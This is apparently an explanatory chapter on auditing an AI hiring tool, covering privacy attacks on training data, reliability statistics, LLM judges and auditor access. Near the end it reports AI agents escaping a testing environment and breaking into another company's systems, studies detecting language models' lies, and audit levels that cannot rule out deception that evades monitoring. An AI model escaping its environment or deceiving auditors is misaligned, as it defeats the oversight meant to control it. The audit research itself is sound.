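If the developer cooperates, a tester can plant invented records, called canaries, in the training data and hold back similar ones for comparison. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) had a language model write unusual but readable canaries. They then trained the model further on real company emails mixed with 3,000 of the canaries and held back another 3,000. Canaries contain nobody's personal data, so testers can read them and repeat them in the training data without putting a real person at risk.

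The choice of canary affects the result. A model may memorise an unusual record more easily than an ordinary one, so a test that uses typical résumés as canaries could miss the risk to an applicant with a rare career. Mitchell and colleagues also advise planting canaries in the training run that produces the final model, so that the audit covers the model people will use.

An extraction test checks whether a model can reproduce its training data. The tester usually gives the model the beginning of a record and compares its continuation with the original. Mitchell and colleagues supplied 50 tokens and compared the next ten. They subtracted the number of matches for canaries they had kept out of training, because a model can guess a predictable ending without having seen it.

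A test can identify a record as part of a model's training data even when the record is very hard to extract from the model. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) took the 1,000 records that their test rated most likely to be in one model's training data, and 713 of them were. Even the easiest of them to extract would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. A developer therefore can't show that membership is secret by showing that records are hard to extract. Toolkits such as Meta's, which Melis, Grange and colleagues (2025) describe in *PrivacyGuard*, include both membership and extraction tests.

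If the hiring tool's model completes a canary's random ten-digit phone number, it has memorised the number and can leak it, because a lucky guess is extremely unlikely. A failed test doesn't rule out a leak, since a different prompt or more attempts might still extract the number.

Artificial data can also leak information about the real data used to produce it. Mitchell and colleagues trained a second model on text generated by their first and could still detect the original canaries. A developer that replaces real résumés with artificial ones generated by a model trained on them should therefore test the artificial résumés for leaks before sharing them.

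### Differential privacy and the audit bound

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can affect the result of a calculation, such as a trained model. Developers usually achieve it by limiting each record's influence on every training step and adding random noise. The standard definition compares two datasets, x and x′, that differ only in whether they include one person's data. A training method M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

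P[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(x′) ∈ S] + δ.

The number ε (epsilon) measures the privacy loss, so a smaller ε means stronger privacy. The number δ (delta) is a small allowance for exceptions. If δ is zero and ε is 1, one person's data can make any result at most e (about 2.7) times as likely.

The link to membership inference takes one step. Let S be all the trained models that would lead the tester to say "member". If the record was in the training data, the probability of getting such a model is the true positive rate (TPR). If it wasn't, the probability is the false positive rate (FPR). Ignoring δ, the definition becomes

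TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR, so ε ≥ ln(TPR ÷ FPR).

A test with a true positive rate of 10% and a false positive rate of 0.1% implies that ε is at least ln(100), or about 4.6, so a developer's claim that ε is 2 would be false.

That calculation treats the measured rates as exact. Suppose the tester trained 1,000 models with the record and 1,000 without it, and got 100 true positives and one false positive. A single false positive is very little evidence about the false positive rate, so with standard 95% confidence limits, the tester could conclude only that ε is at least about 2.7.

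A mathematical proof gives an upper limit on ε and an audit gives a lower limit, as Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023) explain in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*. If the audit's lower limit is higher than the proof's upper limit, the proof or the software contains a mistake. But a low audit result does not confirm the developer's claim, because a poor test that can't tell members from non-members shows only that ε is at least zero, which is true of every model.

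### Auditing from one training run

Training a model hundreds of times with and without one record is too expensive for most audits. Steinke and colleagues found a way to test for privacy with one training run. They tossed a coin for each of many test records, called canaries, to decide whether to include it in the training data. After training, the auditor guessed which canaries had been included, and could skip the doubtful cases.

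If δ is zero, differential privacy limits the chance that each guess is correct to e^ε ÷ (e^ε + 1), which is 73% when ε is 1. An auditor who guessed correctly 800 times out of 1,000 could therefore reject a claim that ε was 1, because that result implies an ε of at least 1.39, or about 1.25 after allowing for sampling error. When Steinke and colleagues tried the method on an image classifier whose ε was proven to be at most 4, they could show that ε was at least 1.8.

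Later work has studied the gap between those two numbers. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) explains that an audit using one training run gives valid results that may stay below the true privacy loss, while an audit that repeats the training can in principle approach it. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) narrows the gap by using the bell-shaped pattern that canaries' scores tend to follow, instead of reducing each score to a yes or no.

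The gap matters most when privacy is strong. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) reports one-run audits of image classifiers trained with different privacy limits. At an ε of 1, every kind of canary tested gave a lower bound close to zero, and results varied widely between runs. An auditor who saw only those results could not tell whether the classifier protected privacy well or the test was too weak to detect leaks.

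### The dispute over large language models

Researchers have argued for years about whether membership inference works on large language models. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) suggests two reasons it is difficult. Developers train these models on huge datasets, often in a single pass, so each document may leave little trace. Documents in the training data can also share so much wording with documents outside it that the two are hard to tell apart.

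Several earlier studies had reported AUCs of around 0.8, but many had used flawed comparison sets. The researchers often lacked a proper sample of non-members, so they used documents published before a model's training cutoff as members and later ones as non-members. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) lists one set that compared Wikipedia text from before 2017 with text from after 2023. A simple program could separate the two by looking for recent names and events, without using the model.

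*SoK* (2024), a review of this research, ran a word-counting program on six such datasets and found strong differences between members and non-members in all of them. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that programs with no access to the model have beaten the published methods on the same data. It proposes comparing documents used just before and just after a saved point in a model's training, since both groups come from the same source.

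*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) argues that nobody can know a test's false positive rate without a proper sample of records the model wasn't trained on, so a writer can't use such a test to prove that a company trained on a particular article. This is a serious objection to tests by outsiders, but it has less force against an audit with planted records. There, coin tosses decide which records go into the training data, and the ones left out provide the missing sample.

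Fairer tests have produced modest results. Hayes and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models to test LiRA properly. It beat guessing, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 under typical training conditions. When they trained a small model twice on half the data instead of once on all of it, the AUC rose from 0.62 to 0.74. Shi and colleagues tested 18 methods on matched documents, and the best had an average AUC of 0.68. Deliberately mismatching the documents changed some methods' AUCs by up to 0.42.

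*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence. The researchers paired similar documents and chose one from each pair at random to insert into the training data, replacing existing passages. They then used this data to repeat a late stage in the training of OLMo 2 1B, an open language model. The official model was an almost ideal reference because it was trained on the same data apart from the replaced passages.

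In each of 4,832 pairs of new documents, one was inserted into the training data once. The model's predictions improved more for the inserted document than for its partner in 85% of the pairs. A single exposure therefore has a measurable effect, but it is usually too small to identify an individual document. Even with the ideal reference model, the test identified only 3.8% of training documents at a false positive rate of 1%. If one in 500 of the documents tested were in the training data, more than 99% of the positive results would be wrong. Methods without a reference model did little better than guessing.

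A collection of documents is much easier to detect. With the ideal reference, the test needed 13 matched pairs for an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on the inserted documents. With an earlier public version of the model as the reference, it needed 87. This supports the argument in *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) that the method works on language models when testers combine many documents.

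Some individual documents were also easy to detect:

- When Banaei and colleagues inserted academic papers eight times each, the test found 79% of them at a 1% false positive rate, although this part of the experiment had only about 100 pairs.
- The test found 52% of posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange when the researchers set a separate threshold for them.

The model in the experiment also became better at predicting academic papers that nobody had inserted, because it had trained on similar ones. This improvement was larger than the extra effect of inserting a particular paper. Without matched non-members for comparison, an auditor could easily mistake familiarity with a subject for training on a specific document.

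By late 2026 the two sides disagreed less than their papers' titles suggest. Membership inference rarely identifies a single document that appeared once in a language model's training data, but it can work for repeated text and for collections of documents that have a good comparison set. The models in the experiments by Hayes and Banaei had about a billion parameters at most, far fewer than leading commercial models, so the exact figures may not apply to those larger models.

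What a privacy test can show about the hiring tool depends largely on how the developer used past applications. A test with planted résumés has a much better chance of revealing a problem if the developer trained the model repeatedly on a few thousand applications than if each résumé was among trillions of words used to train a general model. In the second case, failing to detect a résumé is weak evidence that the tool protects privacy.

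### What the application gives away

Differential privacy limits what a model reveals about its training data. It would not stop the hiring tool from showing one applicant's file to another, because the tool also reads current files each time it runs. In Singapore's first pilot, testers checked for inappropriate disclosure in only three of the 17 AI applications.

A tester could check whether the hiring tool leaks other users' data by creating two applicant accounts and putting an invented phone number in one. The tester would then log in to the other account and try to get the number by asking the chatbot for it, requesting a summary of similar candidates, or changing the record number in a web address. If the number appears, the tool has leaked it.

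Documents need a similar test. The tester could give a recruiter access to one shop's applications, then ask questions that only another shop's files could answer. The recruiter should still get correct answers about their own shop.

An application's hidden instructions can also contain private information, such as how an employer ranks candidates. A tester can add a meaningless phrase to the instructions, try to make the application repeat them, and search its answers for the phrase. The application might paraphrase the instructions, which the search would miss, so the tester should also read a sample of the answers.

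As with AI agents, the tester also needs records of which files the application opened and where it sent information. The UK's data protection regulator audited recruitment tools and found that some providers automatically recorded what users did but didn't properly review the records (ICO, *AI tools in recruitment*, 2024). Nobody would have noticed if someone had looked at applicants' files without permission.

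The ICO suggests yearly outside assessments that include penetration tests, in which security specialists try to break into a system. It also suggests changing the firm that does the assessments from time to time. One provider had 20 to 25 security assessments a year. A good penetration test might well have found the forgotten McHire account with the password "123456".

A successful break-in proves that a weakness exists. A failed one covers only the accounts, prompts and settings that the testers tried.

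### What only an audit of records and practice can find

The ICO audited recruitment tool providers between August 2023 and May 2024. Its auditors read policies, technical documents and other evidence, and interviewed privacy and technical staff. They made 296 recommendations, many about problems that testing a model would not have revealed.

Some providers had collected information from millions of people's profiles on job sites and social media, and those people rarely knew. One provider promised to keep profiles for only a year but restarted that period whenever it updated them, so it kept most of them indefinitely. Another provider's privacy policy referred applicants to the recruiters' policies for details, and those policies referred them back to the provider's.

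Several providers had also misunderstood their legal role. Under UK law, a "controller" decides why and how to use personal data, while a "processor" only follows a controller's instructions. Some providers called themselves processors even though they used applicants' data to build their own products, which made them controllers and gave them more responsibilities. An auditor can discover this by comparing a contract with what the company does.

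The audits also found a conflict between checking for bias and protecting privacy. Some providers guessed applicants' sex and ethnicity from their names to monitor bias, often without telling them or having a lawful basis. The ICO found these guesses too inaccurate for this purpose. It suggested asking applicants in an optional survey, which is more accurate and transparent but leaves gaps when people don't answer.

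Interviews and documents can also miss faults. A policy may require a company to delete old applications while a software fault keeps them. An auditor can check by asking staff to search for a record that should have been deleted. The ICO describes its findings as a "snapshot in time", and they come from providers that agreed to an audit. Its audits also excluded generative AI, so they probably would not have covered the retailer's tool.

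The regulator's later work on automated hiring decisions involved more employers but examined them less closely. SCL's *ICO consults on updated guidance on automation in recruitment* (2026) reports that more than 30 employers gave evidence voluntarily. ICO's *Recruitment rewired* says the work was "not an audit or investigation", so it can't show whether those employers complied with the law.

European data protection authorities said in December 2024 that the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, applies to many models trained on personal data, because such models can memorise it. *PANAME* (2025), from the French regulator CNIL, explains that a developer who wants to treat a model as anonymous, and so outside the GDPR, will very often have to show that it resists privacy attacks.

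CNIL and its partners are building a shared software library for these tests, because research code is often hard for companies to use and there is no standard way to run it. They invited organisations to try the library in spring 2026 and planned to publish it that autumn. According to CNIL's *Appel à manifestation d’intérêt (AMI)* (2026), running the tests may itself count as processing personal data, so testers need a legal basis and secure systems.

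A common library of attacks would make results easier to compare, but a model could resist all of them and still be vulnerable to one that researchers invent later. Regulators will have to decide how much testing a model must withstand to be called anonymous, and what happens to that status when a better attack appears.

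## How much testing shows that a system is reliable

A hiring tool can treat groups fairly and keep applicants' data safe but still misread one résumé in ten. To be reliable, it has to give correct results across the whole range of résumés it should handle, and keep giving them when someone repeats a request or slightly rewords a résumé without changing its meaning. A tester therefore needs many different résumés, reworded copies and repeated runs, because a tool that scores a thousand résumés correctly once may still score some of them differently the next day.

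### How many tests it takes to see a failure

If the tool fails on a share p of résumés (its failure rate), a test with n randomly chosen résumés has a 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ chance of revealing at least one failure, by the formula applied earlier to Singapore's Starter Kit. Setting that chance equal to the confidence the tester wants and solving for n gives

n = ln(1 − confidence) ÷ ln(1 − failure rate).

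For a failure rate of 1% and a confidence of 95%, this is ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.99), or 299 résumés after rounding up. Rarer failures take far more tests:

| Failure rate | Tests for 95% confidence | Tests for 99.99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 917 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 9,206 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 92,099 |

The Starter Kit's mistaken figure of 10,000 prompts for the bottom right-hand cell also appears in the AI Verify Foundation's report on the 2025 pilot, in a guest article by Safeer Mohiuddin, a co-founder of the testing firm Guardrails AI. The figure probably comes from dividing 1 by the failure rate of 0.0001, which gives the number of prompts in which a tester would expect one failure on average, but a tester who runs that many still has a 37% chance of seeing none.

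Mohiuddin is still right that brute-force testing is impractical for finding rare failures. A tester who runs 300 cases, about as many as in most of the pilot's tests, has only a 3% chance of finding a fault that affects one request in 10,000.

### What a clean result rules out

The same formula also gives the highest failure rate still possible after a perfect test result. If the tool handles 300 résumés without a failure, that rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 1%, at 95% confidence. For a retailer with 50,000 applicants a year, this could mean up to 500 misread résumés. Dividing three by the number of tests gives approximately the same rate. Kaur (2026) traces the underlying calculation to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*.

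A single failure in 300 tests would raise the limit to about 1.6%. If a developer requires the tool to fail less than 5% of the time, a tester can accept no more than eight failures in 300 and still be 95% confident that the tool meets that requirement. Fifteen failures would put the observed rate at 5%, but the true rate could be higher.

A clean result can also be weak evidence that a system has improved, especially when failures are rare. Kaur considers a test with 520 prompts, the size of a public set of harmful requests called AdvBench. Suppose a developer claims to have cut the failure rate from 0.1% to 0.05%. The old version would pass all 520 prompts about 59% of the time and the new one about 77% of the time, so a perfect score hardly distinguishes them. A perfect score would be much stronger evidence of a cut from 1% to 0.5%, because the new version would be about 14 times as likely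 as the old one to achieve it.

Readers can make these calculations only if they know how many tests there were and what counted as one test. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero and near-zero results that AI developers published. OpenAI's figure came from repeated attempts at one task, while Anthropic's counted separate challenges, each with up to 30 attempts. A "0%" reported without these details may also be a rounded figure, such as 0.4%.

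Repeating tests is a particular problem because the formula assumes that tests are independent. Suppose a tester runs 30 résumés ten times each and sees 300 correct results. If the outcome depends entirely on the résumé, the tester has only 30 independent results. The failure rate could then be as high as about 9.5%, rather than the 1% limit that 300 independent tests would give.

### Whether the tests resemble real use

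Every figure so far is also correct only if the tester chose inputs at random from those the tool will receive in use. Suppose the tool fails on 0.2% of office résumés and 5% of warehouse résumés. If only 5% of the test résumés are for warehouse jobs, the measured failure rate will be about 0.4%. If 40% of the retailer's real applicants want warehouse jobs, the tool will fail about 2.1% of the time. Running ten times as many tests with the same mix would make the 0.4% estimate more precise but no closer to 2.1%.

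The tester can correct this error by measuring each group separately and weighting each result by that group's share of real applicants. This is harder with invented inputs, because nobody knows what share of real use they represent. A language model asked for 1,000 résumés may write only tidy ones with conventional headings, while real applicants also send two-column layouts and photographs of printed pages. IMDA likewise recommends public benchmarks only when they represent the application's context.

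Red-teaming deliberately departs from ordinary use, so if a fifth of attacks on the tool succeed, it doesn't follow that the tool fails a fifth of applicants. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that an attack success rate is a meaningful estimate only for a stated mix of attacks, way of running them and definition of success. For example, one team might try each attack once, while another tries each ten times and counts it as successful if any attempt works. If every attempt has an independent 10% chance of working, the first team would expect a success rate of 10% and the second about 65% for the same system.

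Attacks can still be very informative. Kaur gives the example of a procedure that would break an unsafe system 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. A single failed attack is then nine times as likely with a safe system as with an unsafe one. A procedure that breaks both kinds of system 90% of the time is just as successful against unsafe systems, but its results don't help a tester tell which kind they have. To measure these rates, however, a tester needs some systems already known to be safe and others known to be unsafe.

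Failures often cluster, which makes the choice of test inputs more important. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested three small language models on school mathematics problems, generating about 100,000 versions of each problem by changing the names and numbers. For one problem, about 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, involved the fraction 2/7. In one example, the model correctly worked out that there were 84 golf balls but then gave two-sevenths of 84 as 12 instead of 24. A test that never included that fraction would have made the model look much more reliable than it was.

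The researchers used this clustering to reduce the amount of testing needed. Their method runs a first batch of questions, notes which names and numbers go with failures, and samples those more heavily. It then gives less weight to failures on questions that were more common in the test than in the full set. In the best case, this cut the number of runs needed for a given precision by a factor of 156. The method could also separate models that an ordinary benchmark would rate as equal. On another problem, two models with accuracy above 99.9% had failure rates of 0.025% and 0.061%.

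Applying this to a hiring tool would be harder. The researchers could list every possible question and knew every correct answer, and they reported results only where failures were common enough to measure. A tester can't list every résumé, but the general approach still works. The tester can look for kinds of résumé that cause trouble, test more of them, and correct for the oversampling.

### When a language model marks the answers

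Testers need a way to decide whether each output is a failure. Fixed rules work when the right answer is a number or a date. But they can't easily check whether a written summary of a candidate is fair to the original, and people can't read 92,000 summaries, so testers often use an LLM judge.

In the pilot report, PwC's Leigh Bates points out that LLM judges are fast and don't get tired. Bates also warns that their reasoning is hard to audit and that a judge might favour outputs from its own family of models, although PwC had not seen this in its assessments. PwC sells testing tools built on LLM judges, so it has an interest in their reputation.

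Researchers have found several consistent biases in LLM judges. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) reviews evidence that judges favour answers in certain positions and give longer answers higher scores even when the extra text adds nothing. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) says that an answer's sentiment can also sway judges, and calls their preference for their own outputs especially worrying because it can undermine the whole evaluation.

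These biases vary between models. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), most of the five judges preferred longer answers, but Claude Sonnet 4 preferred concise ones. When the longer answer was more complete, all five usually chose it, with accuracies between 88% and 100%. Judges also did not uniformly favour their own model family. A tester therefore has to measure the errors of each judge on the task it will be used for, because a standard correction for "LLM bias" won't work.

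### Correcting the judge's count

To measure those errors, people label a sample of outputs as good or failed, and the tester compares their labels with the judge's. This comparison, called calibration, gives the judge's sensitivity, which is the share of true failures it catches, and its specificity, which is the share of good outputs it passes.

Suppose a judge flags 8% of the hiring tool's summaries as failures. Calibration shows that it catches 80% of true failures and clears 95% of good summaries. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

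true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

The tool's estimated failure rate is therefore (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03 ÷ 0.75, or 4%, which is half the judge's figure of 8%.

Suppose, for example, that 40 of 1,000 summaries are true failures. The judge catches 32 of them and wrongly flags 48 of the 960 good summaries, or 5%. Most of its 80 flags are therefore false alarms. The same judge would flag about 5% of the summaries from a perfect tool. At high failure rates, its flags understate the number of failures, because missed failures outnumber false alarms.

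The calibration limits how precise the corrected figure can be. Suppose the tester ran 1,000 summaries and based the two error rates on 100 good summaries and 100 failed ones. Lee and colleagues' method would give a 95% confidence interval for the true failure rate of zero to more than 9%. Running more summaries would barely narrow the interval, because most of the uncertainty comes from the estimate of specificity. If people labelled 1,000 good summaries instead of 100, the interval would be about 1% to 7%.

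For rare failures, it may be better to estimate the rate from human labels alone. If people labelled 200 randomly chosen summaries and found eight failures, the estimate would again be 4%, with a margin of roughly 3 percentage points. That is more precise than the judge's corrected figure, which requires the same number of human labels. Lee and colleagues found that a calibrated judge has the greatest advantage when the true rate is near 50%. On Chatbot Arena, where people compare chatbots' answers, none of the seven judges they tested beat human labels alone, though one judge did on an easier benchmark. A judge could still help the tester find likely failures for people to examine.

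The correction also assumes that the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes in calibration as in the real test. It still works if failures are more common in one set than in the other, but it can go wrong if the kinds of failure differ. For example, people might have calibrated the judge on invented job titles, while the hiring tool mostly leaves out periods of part-time work.

### The same question asked again

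A correct answer on one try may have been lucky. To measure how much this matters, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on 544 simple tasks, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The tasks come in 136 groups of four, each with an original and three close variants that change the names, order or layout. The researchers ran every task six times and used the results to calculate how often a model would get all four tasks in a group right on four tries each, for 16 correct answers out of 16.

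The five best models gave the right answer 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When they had to get all 16 tries right, they averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Small gaps between models also grew. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind when all 16 had to be right.

If a model had an independent 97% chance of success on every try, it would get 16 in a row right about 61% of the time. The best models did better than that because their failures were concentrated on a few tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.9% of tasks right at least once in four tries and 97.5% right all four times, so it mostly failed the same tasks each time. The figures for the much weaker Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite were 83.6% and 52.6%, so its success on many tasks depended on chance.

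These two patterns need different tests and different repairs. Running the same résumé through a tool repeatedly will show whether its answers vary by chance. If they do, the developer may be able to improve the tool by taking a majority vote. A tool that always misreads a certain layout will pass repeatability tests on that layout because it is consistently wrong. Only a new résumé with a known correct answer will reveal this fault, and a majority vote won't fix it.

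Rewording a task also affected whether models got it right. When one of the 12 most consistent models failed in a group of four related tasks, it usually failed on only one of them and got the other three right on all six tries. A model that succeeds on one version of a task may therefore still fail on a similar version. In 8% of wrong answers, the model answered a familiar version of the question, such as a well-known riddle, and missed the detail the researchers had changed.

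Kelly and colleagues deliberately kept only tasks that at least one earlier model had failed, so the 86% does not estimate how reliable these models are in everyday work. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and a hiring tool that reads plain text would avoid most of those. Individual human testers also made mistakes, getting about 91% of the originals right on one try, but the researchers did not measure how consistent people were.

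An LLM judge marked the answers. The researchers had another model check those marked wrong, and it flagged only about 3% of them as possibly correct. They did not report a similar check of the answers marked right, so some wrong answers may have been marked right.

Settings also affected the results. Gemini 4 Carbon's consistency fell from 80.5% to 63.1% when it did less reasoning before each answer. If a developer tests the hiring tool with the most thorough setting and the retailer uses a cheaper one, the test results may not apply. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 63.0%, but would have scored 67.4% if the researchers had not counted refusals and cut-off answers as failures. Counting them as failures is reasonable for simple, harmless tasks, but a tester should decide whether to do so before seeing the results.

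### Repeatability in agents

Agents have more chances to go wrong because they take many steps, and each step can affect the next. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 165 general research tasks and 26 customer service tasks, such as changing an airline booking. They ran each task five times under the same conditions. They also reworded the instructions, introduced technical faults and changed the format of the data.

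The study measured consistency separately from success by scoring each task (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. An agent that succeeds in all five of its runs scores 1, as does one that fails all five. Four successes out of five score 0.36, and three score 0.04. Consistency was low across the models. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

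Across models released over 24 months, accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability. Reliability improved moderately on the customer service tasks and hardly at all on the research tasks. Most agents handled technical faults well, such as a tool that stopped responding, but many did noticeably worse when the researchers reworded the instructions. The study used only one set-up for each kind of task, and its exact scores may be out of date because the companies have since released stronger models.

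The researchers used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24, including wrong answer keys. Agents did better on the corrected set. When an agent fails a task, testers should therefore check the task for errors before attributing the failure to the agent.

Other recent studies found similar instability. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that an agent built on GPT-5 completed about 78% of tasks at least once in ten attempts, but only about 36% on all ten. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) ran five agents five times on each of 108 professional tasks. Depending on the agent, the result changed between pass, partial pass and fail on 18% to 46% of tasks.

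Sediqin and colleagues also checked whether 84 recorded passes could be confirmed. They reran the benchmark's own marking program, looked for evidence that the agent had done the work, compared the agent's final report with what had happened, and repeated the task. All four checks confirmed only 19 of the passes. An auditor who accepts a developer's single successful demonstration could thus be relying on luck, a shortcut or a marking error.

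### Dividing a testing budget

Testers have to choose between trying more inputs and repeating the ones they have. If the hiring tool misreads a certain résumé 10% of the time, there is a 59% chance that five runs will all be correct, but only a 12% chance that 20 runs will be. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) found that estimates for each prompt settled after about 20 to 50 runs.

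For the hiring tool, a sensible plan would be to run several thousand varied résumés once, then repeat and reword a few hundred of them, some chosen at random and others because they seem likely to cause failures. The tester should report results for the random and hand-picked résumés separately, since only the random ones can support an estimate of the overall failure rate.

The acceptable failure rate depends on what happens after a mistake. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time but fails unpredictably may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it acts alone. If recruiters read every résumé themselves and use the tool's summary only as a reminder, they may catch its errors. If the tool rejects applicants automatically, a 1% failure rate means one applicant in 100 gets a wrong result and nobody is there to notice.

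## Access, payment and qualifications: what makes an audit independent

A tester who wants to run several thousand résumés through the hiring tool needs the developer's permission, and the retailer's records to check whether those résumés resemble real ones. Even an auditor with no ties to either company may therefore see only what they choose to show. Independence also depends on who picks and pays the auditor, and whether the auditor knows enough to notice a wrong answer.

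### What each kind of access can support

New York's rules on bias audits say little about access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that they leave the auditor to decide how to examine the algorithm and what evidence to collect. They don't specify whether the audit should cover the tool alone or the whole decision process around it. These choices limit what an auditor can claim about the retailer's tool:

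| What the auditor can use | Bias | Privacy | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and answers only | Whether a changed name changes the score | Whether one user can get another's data | How often the tool fails on the auditor's own résumés |
| The model's probabilities | Small shifts that a yes-or-no answer hides | Whether a record was probably in the training data | How close an answer was to going the other way |
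| Logs of real use | Actual selection rates | Who opened which files | Whether the test résumés resemble real ones |
| Training data | Whether past decisions favoured one group | Whether the developer kept data it had promised to delete | Whether the training data included the test questions |
| Model internals | Which internal signals of race or sex affect the score | Stronger tests for memorised records | Signs that a reported answer isn't genuine |
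| Documents and staff interviews | Who decided that a gap was acceptable | Whether the company had a legal basis for collecting the data | What staff do after a failure |

A company being audited can't always grant the access an auditor needs. Davis and colleagues describe an audit of AI development at the drug company AstraZeneca. Outside partners had supplied models and training data, which limited what the company and its auditors could examine. Similarly, the retailer probably can't show an auditor the developer's code unless its contract allows it.

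Developers often resist giving auditors access to a model's internals. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tried to measure what auditors lose without it. They trained neural networks to act as auditors and varied how many queries each network had, how large it was, and how many of the audited model's inner layers it could see.

The first task was to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups, where the largest possible gap is 1. When the auditing network was reasonably large, going from a handful of queries to 100 cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. Access to the model's inner layers cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

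The gap in selection rates between two groups is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so auditors can estimate it more precisely by running more queries. If a hiring tool selects about 30% of each group, the estimated gap has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points with 100 résumés per group and about 2 points with 1,000. A bias auditor with limited bargaining power should therefore ask for more queries and real records before asking for the model's internals.

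The second task was to tell whether a reported answer was the model's real answer. The auditing networks did no better than guessing when they saw only yes-or-no answers, however many queries they had. On average, seeing the raw score behind each answer raised their AUC (0.5 for guessing, 1 for a perfect test) by 0.08. Access to the inner layer closest to the output added another 0.06, and access to the one closest to the input added 0.05.

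For the third task, Goyal and colleagues tried to detect lies told by four large language models. Access to a single inner layer helped more than a large increase in data. The AUC was 0.92 with that layer and 100 transcripts, compared with 0.90 without the layer and with 3,000 transcripts. But even with full access and the most data, the AUC fell from 0.99 on the kind of lie used in training to 0.67 on other kinds. An auditor with full access to a model could therefore still miss a form of deception that the test wasn't built for.

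The first two experiments used very small models with only five inputs, and a better method might get more from the same access. The figures are therefore most useful for comparing kinds of access, and don't show how many queries an auditor would need to test a commercial product.

Auditors also need someone to explain the documents and data they receive. Krywko (2026), in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies. Chiodo says that an auditor with a million documents can get as little done as one with none, and that auditors mainly "need access to people".

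An investigation at OpenAI shows how much the terms of access can matter. The company's AI agents had escaped a testing environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. According to Goyal and colleagues, the only outside investigation was by three researchers, who spent six days at OpenAI's offices working on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. Under those terms, even researchers with no ties to the company could not have tested whether the model would do the same thing again.

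### Four levels of assurance

Readers of an audit report need to know how much access the auditors had. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" for audits of the companies that build the most advanced models. It argues that auditors should examine the whole company, because an accurate audit of one product can still mislead. For example, a company's best-known chatbot might be well protected while its staff use a riskier version internally.

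| Level | Time and access | What the auditor can find | What the auditor can't rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions, some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, obvious failures of safeguards | Differences between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment |
| 2. Moderate | Months or longer; some model internals, samples of logs and training data, interviews across the company | Careless practice, selective reporting of good results | Problems outside the samples, sophisticated fraud |
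| 3. High | Several years; full access to models, data and decisions | Most concealment, large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| 4. Very high | Continuous; several separate teams, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including quite small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

A level 1 auditor might query the hiring tool for three weeks and accept the developer's description of its training data. A level 2 auditor would also repeat some of the developer's own bias tests, inspect samples of the data and ask staff whether they had followed the written procedure. Both could find honest mistakes, but neither could guarantee that nobody had hidden anything.

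Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for advanced AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they considered level 3 very difficult at best and level 4 infeasible. They roughly estimate that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at level 1, $1 million or more at level 2, and several million dollars a year at levels 3 and 4. These estimates are for very large companies, and a small developer of hiring software could hardly afford even a level 1 audit. Several contributors work for organisations that test AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and so stand to gain from demand for deeper audits.

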